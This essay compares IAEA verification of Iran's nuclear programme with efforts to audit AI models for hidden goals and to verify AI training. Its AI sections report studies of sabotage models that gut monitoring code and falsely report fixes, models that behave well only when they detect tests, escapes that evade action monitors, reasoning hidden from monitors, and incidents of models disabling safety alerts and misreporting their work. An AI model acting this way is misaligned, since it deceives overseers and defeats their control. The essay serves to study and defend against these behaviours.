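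Although the broader conclusion is a finding about nuclear material, it could end restrictions on tanks and missiles but not the limits on enrichment. The likely reason is that the conclusion covers only the past. The fixed limits on enrichment were meant to keep Iran well short of a weapon in the years ahead, however honest its declarations had been.

The blog post argues that Iran must have asked for the clause, because the five nuclear-weapon states cannot receive the broader conclusion and neither the EU nor Germany had an obvious reason to want it in the text. This is plausible, since Iran stood to gain from an earlier end date. But the post cites no negotiator, and other parties had possible motives too. Russia and China could expect to sell Iran weapons once the arms restrictions ended, and Western governments might have wanted to give Iran a reason to cooperate with inspectors.

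The agency normally draws the broader conclusion only for states with an Additional Protocol in force. Iran had signed one in 2003 but never ratified it. Under the deal, Iran would apply the Protocol provisionally and had to seek ratification only on Transition Day. To bring Transition Day forward, it would therefore probably have had to ratify the Protocol years before the deal required it to.

### Five years of access

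Iran began applying the Protocol in January 2016, so the agency could again demand the wider declarations and make short-notice visits. The deal also set a timetable for dealing with older suspicions about weapons research. The director general had to deliver a "final assessment" of all past and present issues by 15 December 2015, and the six powers would then propose a Board resolution "with a view to closing the issue". The deal preserved the Board's right to decide for itself, and the Board closed the matter that December.

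That looks premature given what inspectors found later. In September 2018 Israel's prime minister publicly identified a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, as a secret nuclear store. The agency took swipe samples there in early 2019 and found particles of processed uranium. It also found them at Varamin, and it linked a third undeclared site, Lavisan-Shian, to the same past work. According to the Board's resolution of June 2025, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the agency concluded that the three sites had been part of a structured, undeclared programme that lasted until the early 2000s. It also concluded that Iran had kept unknown nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both at Turquzabad from 2009 until 2018, then moved it somewhere the agency could not trace.

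If this is right, the store was still in use when the Board closed the file, and for the first two years that Iran applied the Protocol. A broader conclusion drawn in 2017 might have been false, and it would have ended the restrictions in the first four rows of the table. The agency did not draw one, which counts in its favour, though 2017 would also have been very early for a country with Iran's history.

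The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, including those on non-US companies that did business with Iran. From 2019, Iran went past the deal's nuclear limits step by step. In February 2021, it stopped applying the Protocol, a little over five years after it had started doing so. The IAEA reports that Iran has since sent no updated declarations under the Protocol and that inspectors have made no complementary access visits. Without the Protocol, Iran could no longer earn the finding that would have ended the restrictions early.

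The restrictions kept expiring anyway. The UN arms restrictions ended in October 2020, while Iran was still applying the Protocol but had not satisfied inspectors about the particles. The UN missile restrictions ended in October 2023, more than two years after the visits had stopped. The EU and Britain kept their own sanctions that October, citing Iran's breaches of the nuclear limits. They could do so because those sanctions, unlike the UN restrictions, did not end automatically.

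### The return of UN sanctions

The deal also contained a way to bring the old sanctions back, known as snapback. Any participant could notify the Security Council that it believed another was guilty of "significant non-performance". The sanctions then returned unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Britain or France could restore the sanctions even if every other member objected.

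Britain, France and Germany gave notice of snapback in late August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. The power to use snapback was due to expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October. The date that would have released Iran from the last UN restrictions therefore gave its critics a reason to act before then.

Iran, Russia and China say that the snapback was invalid and that the resolution expired on schedule. The resolution's text supports the three European governments on one point, since it cancels the October expiry if snapback has already taken effect. Their right to use snapback is more disputable, after the United States had abandoned the deal and they had kept sanctions of their own. The IAEA's Board treats the older resolutions as binding again. These require Iran to suspend all enrichment and set no end date for the suspension.

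### Uranium that inspectors cannot find

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. It had already passed five resolutions since 2020 calling on Iran to cooperate over the undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the inspectors have never seen the plant. The agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

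The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, and by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn its inspectors. Iran suspended cooperation by law in July. In September, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution against the country.

The agency's main concern is the highly enriched uranium. It estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of that. At 60 per cent, the stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Iran had stored some of its 20 and 60 per cent material in tunnels at Isfahan, and in February 2026 the agency reported that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance. It asked for access, and Iran refused.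 On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, starting a second war, and the agency again halted its work in the country.

The agency had warned Iran in January that without reports and access it could not conclude that Iran had not diverted any declared material. Iran replied that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable". For 2025, Iran therefore did not receive even the narrower finding for the material inspectors could not verify. It had received that finding while its enrichment plants were running and inspectors could visit them.

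On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, which it had last done in 2006. Russia, China and Niger voted against. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) attributes the decision to the long investigation into the uranium traces. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China can veto any measure.

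At a Security Council meeting in October, Grossi, the agency's director general, appealed for immediate access, but there had been no breakthrough by the Board's meeting in November. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the previous quarter, and that four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling".

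### Iran's charge of partiality

Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, argued in November that holding Iran responsible for the interruption would blame the victim rather than the aggressor, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. In September, Najafi had said that the strikes made safe access to the damaged plants materially impossible. Iran, Russia and China jointly said that the Board's decision that month politicised a technical matter.

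Iran also worries about where inspectors' information goes. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) describes an Iranian letter objecting to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. A government that expects to be bombed again has a reason not to tell anyone where its uranium is. During the first war, Iranian officials accused Grossi of giving Israel a pretext with a critical report two weeks before the attack. Grossi said at the time that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

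The agency answers that the safeguards agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances. Grossi has said repeatedly that nobody should attack nuclear facilities, whatever the context, and has acknowledged that the strikes created an unprecedented situation. To make cooperation easier, the agency also offered to examine the Isfahan plant's design at Iran's atomic energy headquarters in Tehran, and in November it suggested "technical and gradual measures" for the return of inspectors.

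Iran's complaint is much stronger against some governments on the Board than against the Secretariat. The United States bombed the sites and then backed a resolution condemning Iran for the loss of access to them. But the damage does not explain why Iran has kept inspectors out of undamaged sites. In June 2026 the agency listed thirteen declared facilities that the 2025 strikes had not affected. Three of them are at Bushehr, and inspectors had no access to the other ten during the reporting period. Years before the first strike, Iran had already stopped applying the Protocol and was leaving the questions about the particles unanswered. Israel drew attention to Turquzabad, but the case against Iran there rests on samples that the agency's own inspectors took.

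### What the trigger rewarded

The clause gave Iran a reason to help inspectors, but the reward shrank as the fixed dates approached. If the director general had reported the broader conclusion in June 2018, the missile restrictions would have ended 64 months early. In June 2022, they would have ended 16 months early, and the arms restrictions would already have expired. A government that expects its evaluation to take most of the available time gains little by answering difficult questions instead of waiting.

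The reward also depended on governments that the agency could not control. After 2018, a favourable finding would not have brought back the trade that American sanctions had cut off. Iran then had more to gain by withdrawing inspectors' access than by granting it. Iran had never ratified the Protocol, so it could stop applying it more easily than it could withdraw from a treaty in force. Once Iran stopped, the agency could no longer reach the finding.

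The IAEA would have been in a difficult position even if the deal had survived. A single report from its director general would have opened the way to arms sales and missile trade, so Iran and its potential suppliers would have had a reason to press for the report, and Iran's rivals would have had a reason to try to block it. The agency never came close to the broader conclusion, so this contest never took place. The closest evidence of how it might have gone is the 2015 deadline for closing the file on Iran's weapons research. The parties wrote the outcome they hoped for into the agreement before the agency had finished its assessment.

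The opposite rule, under which restrictions last until the agency reaches the finding, would have prevented them from ending without evidence. But Iran would have had reason to reject it. Even Morocco waited thirteen years for the finding, and a country with powerful enemies might expect to wait forever. Anyone drafting an agreement to end an exclusive AI project once a certifier is satisfied would have to choose between the same two rules.

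A compromise would be to keep the fixed dates but postpone them for as long as inspectors lack the agreed access. Under that rule, the arms restrictions would still have ended in October 2020. The missile restrictions had two years and eight months left when Iran ended Protocol access in February 2021, and they would have stayed in force until Iran had allowed inspectors back for that long. Iran would surely have asked for a matching rule that paused its own obligations if another participant restored sanctions without cause, as it believes the United States did in 2018.

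## What tests can show about hidden goals in AI models

The closest thing auditors currently have to a method for finding hidden goals in an AI model is the alignment audit, which examines the model's behaviour, training records and internal workings. Since early 2025, researchers have tested these audits by planting goals or habits in models and asking auditors to find them. In the largest experiment, success rates ranged from about a fifth to more than four fifths, depending on the auditors' tools and how the researchers had trained the models. Newer models recognise tests more often and can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes some of the evidence less reliable.

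### Three kinds of evidence

To collect behavioural evidence, auditors give a model many different questions, documents or simulated jobs and record what it does in transcripts. AI models now do much of this work. One example is Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Petri expands a short scenario idea into a long conversation with the model under test, then scores the transcript for worrying behaviour.

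Even a large set of scenarios can miss a hidden goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. An auditor who never posed as an Anthropic researcher would have seen nothing odd.

Training records include the text a model learned from, the scores its answers received, and logs of its behaviour during development. Auditors search them for material that could have taught an unwanted goal, or for when a strange behaviour first appeared. But the scoring could also produce a goal that no document describes, and auditors could not find it by searching the text.

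Outside testers often see only the finished model. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, Apollo Research (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models itself, wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. One difficulty with such access is the amount there is to read. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) report that the agents in that incident left about 1,300 transcripts. METR, the evaluation group that investigated, spent roughly $400,000 on using AI models to analyze the material and was still unsure how far to trust those models.

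Evidence about a model's internal workings comes from its activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it reads and writes. One tool, the sparse autoencoder, splits activations into many features, which researchers label with the topics that seem to trigger them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, turn activations into sentences instead. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the activation closely, so the description has to carry real information about it. Training does not directly reward accurate descriptions, so the researchers checked their main findings by other methods. With any of these tools, an auditor can miss a goal that is inactive in the text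 being examined, or mistake something the model is only reading about for one of its own goals.

### One hidden goal and four teams

Nobody knows all the hidden goals that ordinary training has produced, so nobody can count how many of them audits miss. Researchers get around this with auditing games, in which one group plants a goal in a model and another group searches for it without knowing what it is.

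Marks and colleagues ran an influential game of this kind in March 2025 and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a model the aim of getting high scores from its reward model, the program that scores answers during training, even where the scores were mistaken. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed errors in reward models, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit many of these errors. The model also exploited errors left out of the second stage, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits. Finally, they trained it not to admit the aim.

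Three of the four teams could examine the model's internal workings and search its training data, and all three found the goal, using data searches, sparse autoencoders and unusual prompts. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the goal. This is good evidence that access matters, although with one model and four teams it is hard to separate the effect of access from that of skill. The training data was also unusually helpful because it contained documents describing the errors the model exploited.

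The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published another game in December 2025, this time with models that deliberately underperformed on tests. AISI compared ten detection methods. Sheshadri and colleagues summarise the result as another case where conversation alone was not enough to identify the models.

A human team can play a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. AI agents can start afresh each time, so in July 2025 Anthropic gave them the Marks game. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the goal in 13 per cent of attempts, and often failed because it became fixed on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent. These figures may overstate the agents' ability, since the researchers had also used this game to develop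 the agents.

Two other agents in the same project did well at easier or less complete tasks. One built tests for a behaviour that the researchers had named, and in 88 per cent of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Such tests can help confirm a suspicion, but an auditor must already know which behaviour to test for. The other agent held hundreds of conversations in search of anything worrying and brought out 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to review the transcripts to recognise them.

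Anthropic found that searching the training data and examining the model's internals were key to winning the Marks game. Better tools for examining internals may reduce the need for the data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents using their method investigated a deliberately misaligned model better than other agents did, and could succeed without its training data.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

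For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, each in four copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024. Some are habits that appear in many conversations, such as flattering the user. Others are closer to hidden goals, such as trying to make users emotionally attached or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

The researchers trained two of the four copies on example conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and the other two on 40,000 invented documents reporting that the model behaved this way. They then trained every model not to confess, using a milder method for half of them and a stronger one for the rest.

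The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour. The agent could chat with the model normally, and sometimes it could also make the model continue raw text, write the user's next message, or start its answer with words the agent had chosen. A model that has learned to hide something in its own replies may reveal it in these less familiar formats. In some versions, a helper model wrote many varied prompts at once.

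| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text to continue, prompts from a helper | 58.0% |
| Messages in the user's place, prompts from a helper | 53.2% |
| Chosen opening words, prompts from a helper | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three formats without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Changes to activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

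How the researchers had trained a model affected the agent's success at least as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, it succeeded in 22.2 per cent. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on the easier group. On the harder group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

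Tools for examining models' internal workings raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easier group, but slightly lowered it on models with the stronger training. The attempt to make models more honest did particular harm, because the altered models admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads. Sometimes a tool gave a useful clue that the agent didn't follow up. For a model that faked solutions to impossible programming problems, a sparse autoencoder identified features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

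Switching tools sometimes helped far more than repeating runs could have. On one model biased against AI regulation, ordinary chat revealed the bias in 1 of 16 runs. Sparse autoencoders raised this to 8, and two of the methods that used a helper model raised it to 15. An auditor with only ordinary chat would have needed about eleven runs for an even chance of naming the bias at least once, and would then have had up to 110 guesses to check.

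### False alarms

Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often auditors wrongly flag a model without one. Certifiers need to know that rate, because an auditor who flags every model, or none, is no help in deciding which ones to certify.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes audits of five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and two had not. In one scenario, an auditor asked a saboteur to repair a crashed program that monitored AI models for dangerous behaviour. The saboteur emptied the program's lists of warning signs and reported that the program was fixed.

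Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to judge the five models, and he identified all of them correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for the saboteurs and below 50 per cent for the innocent models. The innocent models had also misbehaved at times, and one had given a clearly false report while acting as a monitor.

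Without the researcher, the audit would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. He found the other two by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. Petri had flagged their incriminating transcripts, but the evidence disappeared when Petri condensed thousands of transcripts into averages and a summary. All five models were more erratic than the Claude models Anthropic sells, and this general misbehaviour hid the sabotage.

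The result is encouraging for detecting models that do not try to hide. None of the saboteur models were trained in concealment, and some also sabotaged programming work unrelated to Anthropic, which made them easier to catch. The test also included only two innocent models, too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. A method that wrongly accused 30 per cent of innocent models would still clear both about half the time.

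Automated auditors can learn to raise false alarms. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first tried simple rewards, such as a score for how concerning the auditor's transcripts looked. The auditors learned to make up alarming findings or to state conclusions they had not established. Comparing pairs of investigations worked better, but to keep false alarms rare, Rosu and Wang also had to include targets with nothing planted in them. In their best version, half of the training served this purpose. That auditor's score for avoiding false alarms stayed above 99 per cent, and its investigations were rated slightly higher than those of Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model.

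### From planted goals to real ones

Success in these games may not carry over to goals that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that a short period of extra training changes a small and readable part of a model's internals. A goal that developed over months of training could be spread more widely. The documents used to plant some behaviours also describe them in plain words, which the model can later repeat. AuditBench found that models trained on documents were easier to audit than the others, which supports this concern.

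The auditing agent in AuditBench also had an unusual advantage, because its instructions said that there was a planted behaviour to find. In a real audit, there may be several hidden goals or none, and nobody confirms a correct guess. The target models hid their behaviour because researchers had trained them to deny it. A more capable model with a goal of its own might plan how to hide it and adapt to the auditor.

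Audits may work better on commercial models than the AuditBench results suggest. Researchers trained the AuditBench models specifically not to admit their hidden behaviour when questioned, which developers have no reason to do with a model they intend to sell. Audits also find behaviour that nobody planted. For example, Anthropic's agent brought out a tendency of Claude 4 models to drift into what the company calls a "spiritual bliss" state. But the models did not hide this tendency, so finding it is only weak evidence that audits can find concealed goals.

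The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing tools than for predicting how many real hidden goals an audit would catch. Even the comparisons depend on which model is being tested. Sheshadri and colleagues advise testing each tool on many types of model, because nobody knows which type will resemble future models.

### When a model recognises the test

The saboteurs in the blind audit had no training in recognising tests, but one of them still considered whether it was being tested. When asked to release another model without authorisation, it wrote in its private reasoning that, if this was a test, refusing would build trust and could give it more autonomy for sabotage later. It then refused. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour.

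This ability to recognize a test is called evaluation awareness, and models do not always mention it. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found from the model's activations that it sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. OpenAI says its newer models can often recognize tests too, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

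Awareness of a test matters little unless it changes how a model behaves, so the useful measurement is the size of that change. Anthropic attempted part of this in its November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's tests. An AI investigator with tools for reading activations examined the audit transcripts, and a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43 per cent of transcripts scored that high, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

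These figures appear in the post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), where cheema objects that Anthropic reported neither the direction nor the size of the effect. The objection is fair, since a model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than usual, or might act recklessly because it thinks nothing is real.

There is some evidence that models behave better when they know they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2, the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, was given a task with a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent.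 The author calls the work, which took only a couple of days, very tentative, and the line was far more obvious than the clues in a normal audit. But if the result holds, an audit that the model recognised could understate its cheating almost fivefold. Even the 34 per cent might be too low, since the model could have suspected a test in some runs without the line.

Recklessness is also a danger. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 attempted to attack real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators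 treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model appears to think the situation is simulated. Good behaviour deserves less weight, particularly from a model that is quick to recognise tests.

More realistic tests would help, but Rosu and Wang note that automated auditors still often produce unrealistic investigations. Reading a model's activations is another partial solution, because it can reveal suspicions that don't appear in the model's output.

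### Reasoning that models do not write down

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and auditors can read it. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that monitoring this text can be far more effective than watching only actions and final answers. For example, the saboteur's refusal looked harmless, but its reasoning showed that it had considered whether it was in a test.

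A model's written reasoning is good evidence only if the model needs to write down its thoughts and does not tailor them for a reader. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly poor at controlling their written reasoning, and considered this good news. Two months later, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which drew on 25 interviews with experts, described ways oversight could weaken.

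By December, AISI was observing this in its tests of new models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives several of the figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested earlier managed problems that would take such a student about six minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to do this over very long texts. AISI has no figures for how often models leave content out without being told to.

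AISI also instructed models to break out of simulated restricted environments while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 per cent of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The experiment measured what the model could do when instructed, and gives no evidence that it has a goal of escaping. But it does suggest that auditors could not rely on watching actions alone if models' visible reasoning became less informative.

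Ordinary progress in AI seems to be part of the cause. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how OpenAI's methods of building models affect both abilities. Models that predicted text better after their initial training, and models with some newer designs, could reason better without writing. Later training by trial and error, and training on text from other models, could increase models' control over their written reasoning. Wang and colleagues call the two abilities imperfect stand-ins for how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models grow more capable. OpenAI already acknowledges, in a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, that the reasoning of its model Astra contains less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour than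 that of earlier models.

Developers may be able to slow or partly reverse the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that makes a model's written reasoning more informative about what the model will do. The method substantially restored this informativeness in models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made less informative. It also improved predictions of unmodified models' behaviour on three safety benchmarks. The result is promising for reasoning that models still write down, but the method does not remove their ability to solve problems without writing.

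Auditors could at least learn how much a model can work out without writing its reasoning down. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post from early December, draganover (2026) asks all the leading developers to publish, as OpenAI has, how this ability grows as their models get better at predicting text. An auditor would then have a rough idea of how difficult a plan a model could work out this way.

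## Where the nuclear method fits AI and where it does not

Auditors can test a model only if they have access to it, and a government or company could train one in secret. Someone verifying AI might therefore look for an undeclared project, meaning a large training effort that its owners have not reported, or for a hidden goal inside a reported model. The IAEA's methods suit the search for undeclared projects fairly well, because such projects need a lot of specialised equipment, but are much less suited to finding hidden goals.

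Most published proposals concentrate on equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an ideal arrangement in which an international body approves a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe, before dangerous work begins. But it treats this as too hard to discuss while researchers understand AI safety so poorly, so it substitutes the amount of computing used to train a model.

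### Finding undeclared computing

Training a leading model takes months on thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. In 2023 Baker argued that the main obstacles to inspecting chips resemble problems that governments had already overcome in nuclear arms control. For example, governments may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly all of them tell the IAEA where their nuclear plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker's optimism depended on researchers developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing the data on them, and on governments setting up a limited inspection system early, since all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones.

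Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, worked out a fuller scheme, starting from an IAEA framework. Organisations would declare which large groups of chips they own and what they use them for, and inspectors would check that the declarations are correct and complete. The scheme has four tasks, and each has a rough nuclear counterpart:

| What inspectors would verify | Nuclear counterpart |
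|---|---|
| The developer trained and ran its declared models in the way it declared | Measuring declared material |
| Those models, data and code have the properties the rules require | Checking that declared material is in peaceful use |
| Nobody uses declared data centres for undeclared work | Looking for undeclared production at declared places |
| Nobody has a large undeclared data centre | Looking for undeclared sites elsewhere in the country |

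For the third task, inspectors would keep accounts of computing much as the IAEA keeps accounts of uranium. A data centre running 10,000 chips at full power for 90 days uses 900,000 chip-days. If the declared work should have taken 780,000, the other 120,000 are unaccounted for, enough to keep about 1,300 chips busy the whole time. Inspectors could estimate the true total from power meters. They could also rerun randomly chosen parts of the declared training on their own computers to see whether those parts produce the claimed results.

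Measurement error limits this method, as it does at large reprocessing plants. With an error of 5 per cent, the owner of a centre with 100,000 chips could hide the use of 5,000 of them. Baker and colleagues would count that as a large project, because their threshold is thousands of chips running for several months.

To find undeclared data centres, inspectors would track random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. They would also have to retroactively trace chips already in use. Satellite images and visits to suspicious buildings would help, but Baker and colleagues treat these as supplements, because a government could build underground or spread training across many small sites.

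The same study describes six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The three that depend on people are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The interviews would go further than the Additional Protocol allows. They could be productive, because Meta named 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. A secret is hard to keep among so many people, but fewer will need to know it as AI takes over more of the engineering.

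A government that wants to cheat will exploit the task that inspectors do worst. If inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of catching a violation in three of the tasks and a 40 per cent chance in the fourth, a careful cheat would face only a 40 per cent risk of being caught. The technical layers are not ready to prevent this. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component, and replacing four million AI chips with more secure ones might cost $120 billion.

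Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a given capability requires. A skilled weapon designer can use less plutonium, but physics sets a minimum amount, and nobody knows of a similar minimum for AI. Baker and colleagues therefore expect inspectors to watch the most advanced models for a while, rather than prevent violations forever, so that others have time to prepare defences.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* examines ten ways to detect unauthorised training or data centres, some of which need no cooperation from the suspected country. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) also finds workable approaches, but expects severe political resistance to detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons.

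A search for hidden goals would belong to the second task in the table, checking that declared models have the required properties. Baker and colleagues explain how inspectors could run tests without stealing a model or letting its owner fake the results. They leave open whether the tests are good enough, and describe existing ones as limited. Inspectors could therefore account for every chip in a country and still not know what goals its models have.

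### Borrowing the IAEA's evaluation tools

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, lists 24 tools the IAEA uses in state evaluation and looks for a counterpart to each, for both model development and computing hardware. She then judges how technically complex each counterpart would be, whether it would need several countries to cooperate, who would be willing to introduce it, and how soon they could do so. She discusses three of the tools in detail. She takes no position on whether the world needs an IAEA for AI.

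Krawec's favourite is a public database. The IAEA has an internal one that gathers news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day, tags them by country and facility, and uses AI to rank their relevance. Analysts then confirm or discard each item. An AI version could collect model releases, patents and chip shipping records. She rates its feasibility as high because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission.

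The second tool is voluntary reporting. States can tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, for instance about exports of uranium ore, or report more often. AI developers could likewise publish incidents, known misuse, their use of computing, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Krawec rates this as medium because it depends on the companies' consent, though she thinks the threat of legislation could encourage them to agree.

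Hardware inventories come last. Data centres could confidentially submit itemised lists of their chips, memory, storage, network equipment and cooling systems, as nuclear plants do for their material. This proposal gets a low rating because no international body has the power to demand such lists.

The most feasible of these tools would be the least useful against a determined cheat. A database contains only what people have published, and a voluntary report contains only what a company has chosen to disclose. Of the three, only an inventory could reveal missing chips. Krawec partly addresses this by recommending that analysts compare open sources, company disclosures and outside inspections, as the IAEA does. She also proposes an international research programme on verification, perhaps within the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

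Krawec's proposal covers collecting and comparing information, but has no counterpart to the broader conclusion. It does not specify how much evidence would justify a favourable finding, who would make it or when it would lapse. It would also do little to reveal hidden goals, since a data centre's inventory would look the same whether or not the model running there had one. Krawec wants developers to report more so that they can show they are preventing misuse, such as help with building weapons, and she mentions audits of model behaviour only as a subject for future research.

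### A country and a model compared

A secret weapons programme has to get its uranium from somewhere, which inspectors can check through material accounting, and enrichment leaves telltale isotopes that swipe samples can detect. AI auditors have no equivalent to either method. A model that acquires an extra goal loses nothing they could measure, and two models with the same size, training cost and test scores can pursue different aims. Auditors also know of no trace that only a hidden goal leaves. The lack of such evidence weakens an AI finding more than any other difference between the two cases.

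Rerunning parts of the declared training is a partial substitute. If the declared data and code reproduce the model, someone is less likely to have secretly added a goal in a further round of training. But this method would not expose a goal that arose from the declared training itself, because the records would be accurate.

A model may also recognise an inspection and adapt to it. Governments do this too, as Iran apparently did when it emptied its store at Turquzabad, but the inspection did not change the composition of the uranium particles left behind. In a behavioural test, however, the model produces the evidence and can change it partway through. Claude Fable 5.2, for instance, cheated much less when told that it was in a benchmark. Such adaptation weakens any finding that rests on good behaviour.

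Models that work inside a company can also interfere with its monitoring equipment. According to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), OpenAI disclosed two incidents from October in which its models wrongly switched off safety alerts and monitoring while helping to repair systems, then gave inaccurate accounts of what they had done. According to the article, there was no good explanation yet, so these may have been mistakes. Either way, a certifier would need to keep its audit equipment out of reach of the models it audits, much as the IAEA seals its cameras.

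When a government hides a nuclear programme, some of its people know about it. They place orders, write reports and sometimes talk. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and much intelligence work rely on someone knowing, so these three of the six layers would reveal little about a goal that emerged in training without anyone noticing. A developer could sincerely but wrongly declare that its model has no hidden goals.

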